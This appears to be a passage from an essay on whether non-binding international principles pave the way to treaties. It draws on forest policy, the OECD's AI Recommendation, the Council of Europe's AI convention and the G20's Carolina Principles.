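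The history of forest policy supports the view that non-binding principles can take the place of a treaty. Governments could not agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit, so they adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2007 they adopted another non-binding text on forests, and there is still no global forest treaty. Sceptics argue that such statements reduce the pressure for a treaty because they give ministers an agreement to announce at home. But the forest treaty might have failed anyway, and the principles may have been better than nothing. The effect of principles is also uncertain where a treaty did follow, since governments that were willing to ban torture by treaty might have done so without an earlier declaration.

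The law professor Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law can be a step towards binding law but is often worth having for its own sake, because it lets states cooperate when they are uncertain or disagree. The Council of Europe's negotiators applied similar reasoning to a treaty. The Council's experts recommended considering a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state, because they thought detailed duties could be premature, might hold back innovation and would put states off joining. The treaty demands little of states, but it had only one ratification two years after the signing ceremony.

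The view that non-binding principles are a first step towards a treaty fits the OECD's work on AI fairly well. Five years after the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty that used the OECD's definition of AI and several similar principles. But the Council of Europe's main business is making human rights treaties, and most G20 members have not signed this one. The G20 as a whole has so far used non-binding texts instead of a treaty.

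The Carolina Principles are also poor material for a treaty. They never define "emerging technologies", so drafters would have no equivalent of the OECD's definition to borrow, and they support international cooperation only where it is "voluntary". The American hosts wanted a text that would guide national laws, and a treaty based on it would defeat that purpose. If the principles enter binding law, they will probably do so one at a time, within individual countries. A finance ministry might, for instance, require officials to estimate the cost of delay before they propose a new technology rule. That would change the officials' legal duties, even if nobody outside the ministry knew that the idea came from the G20.
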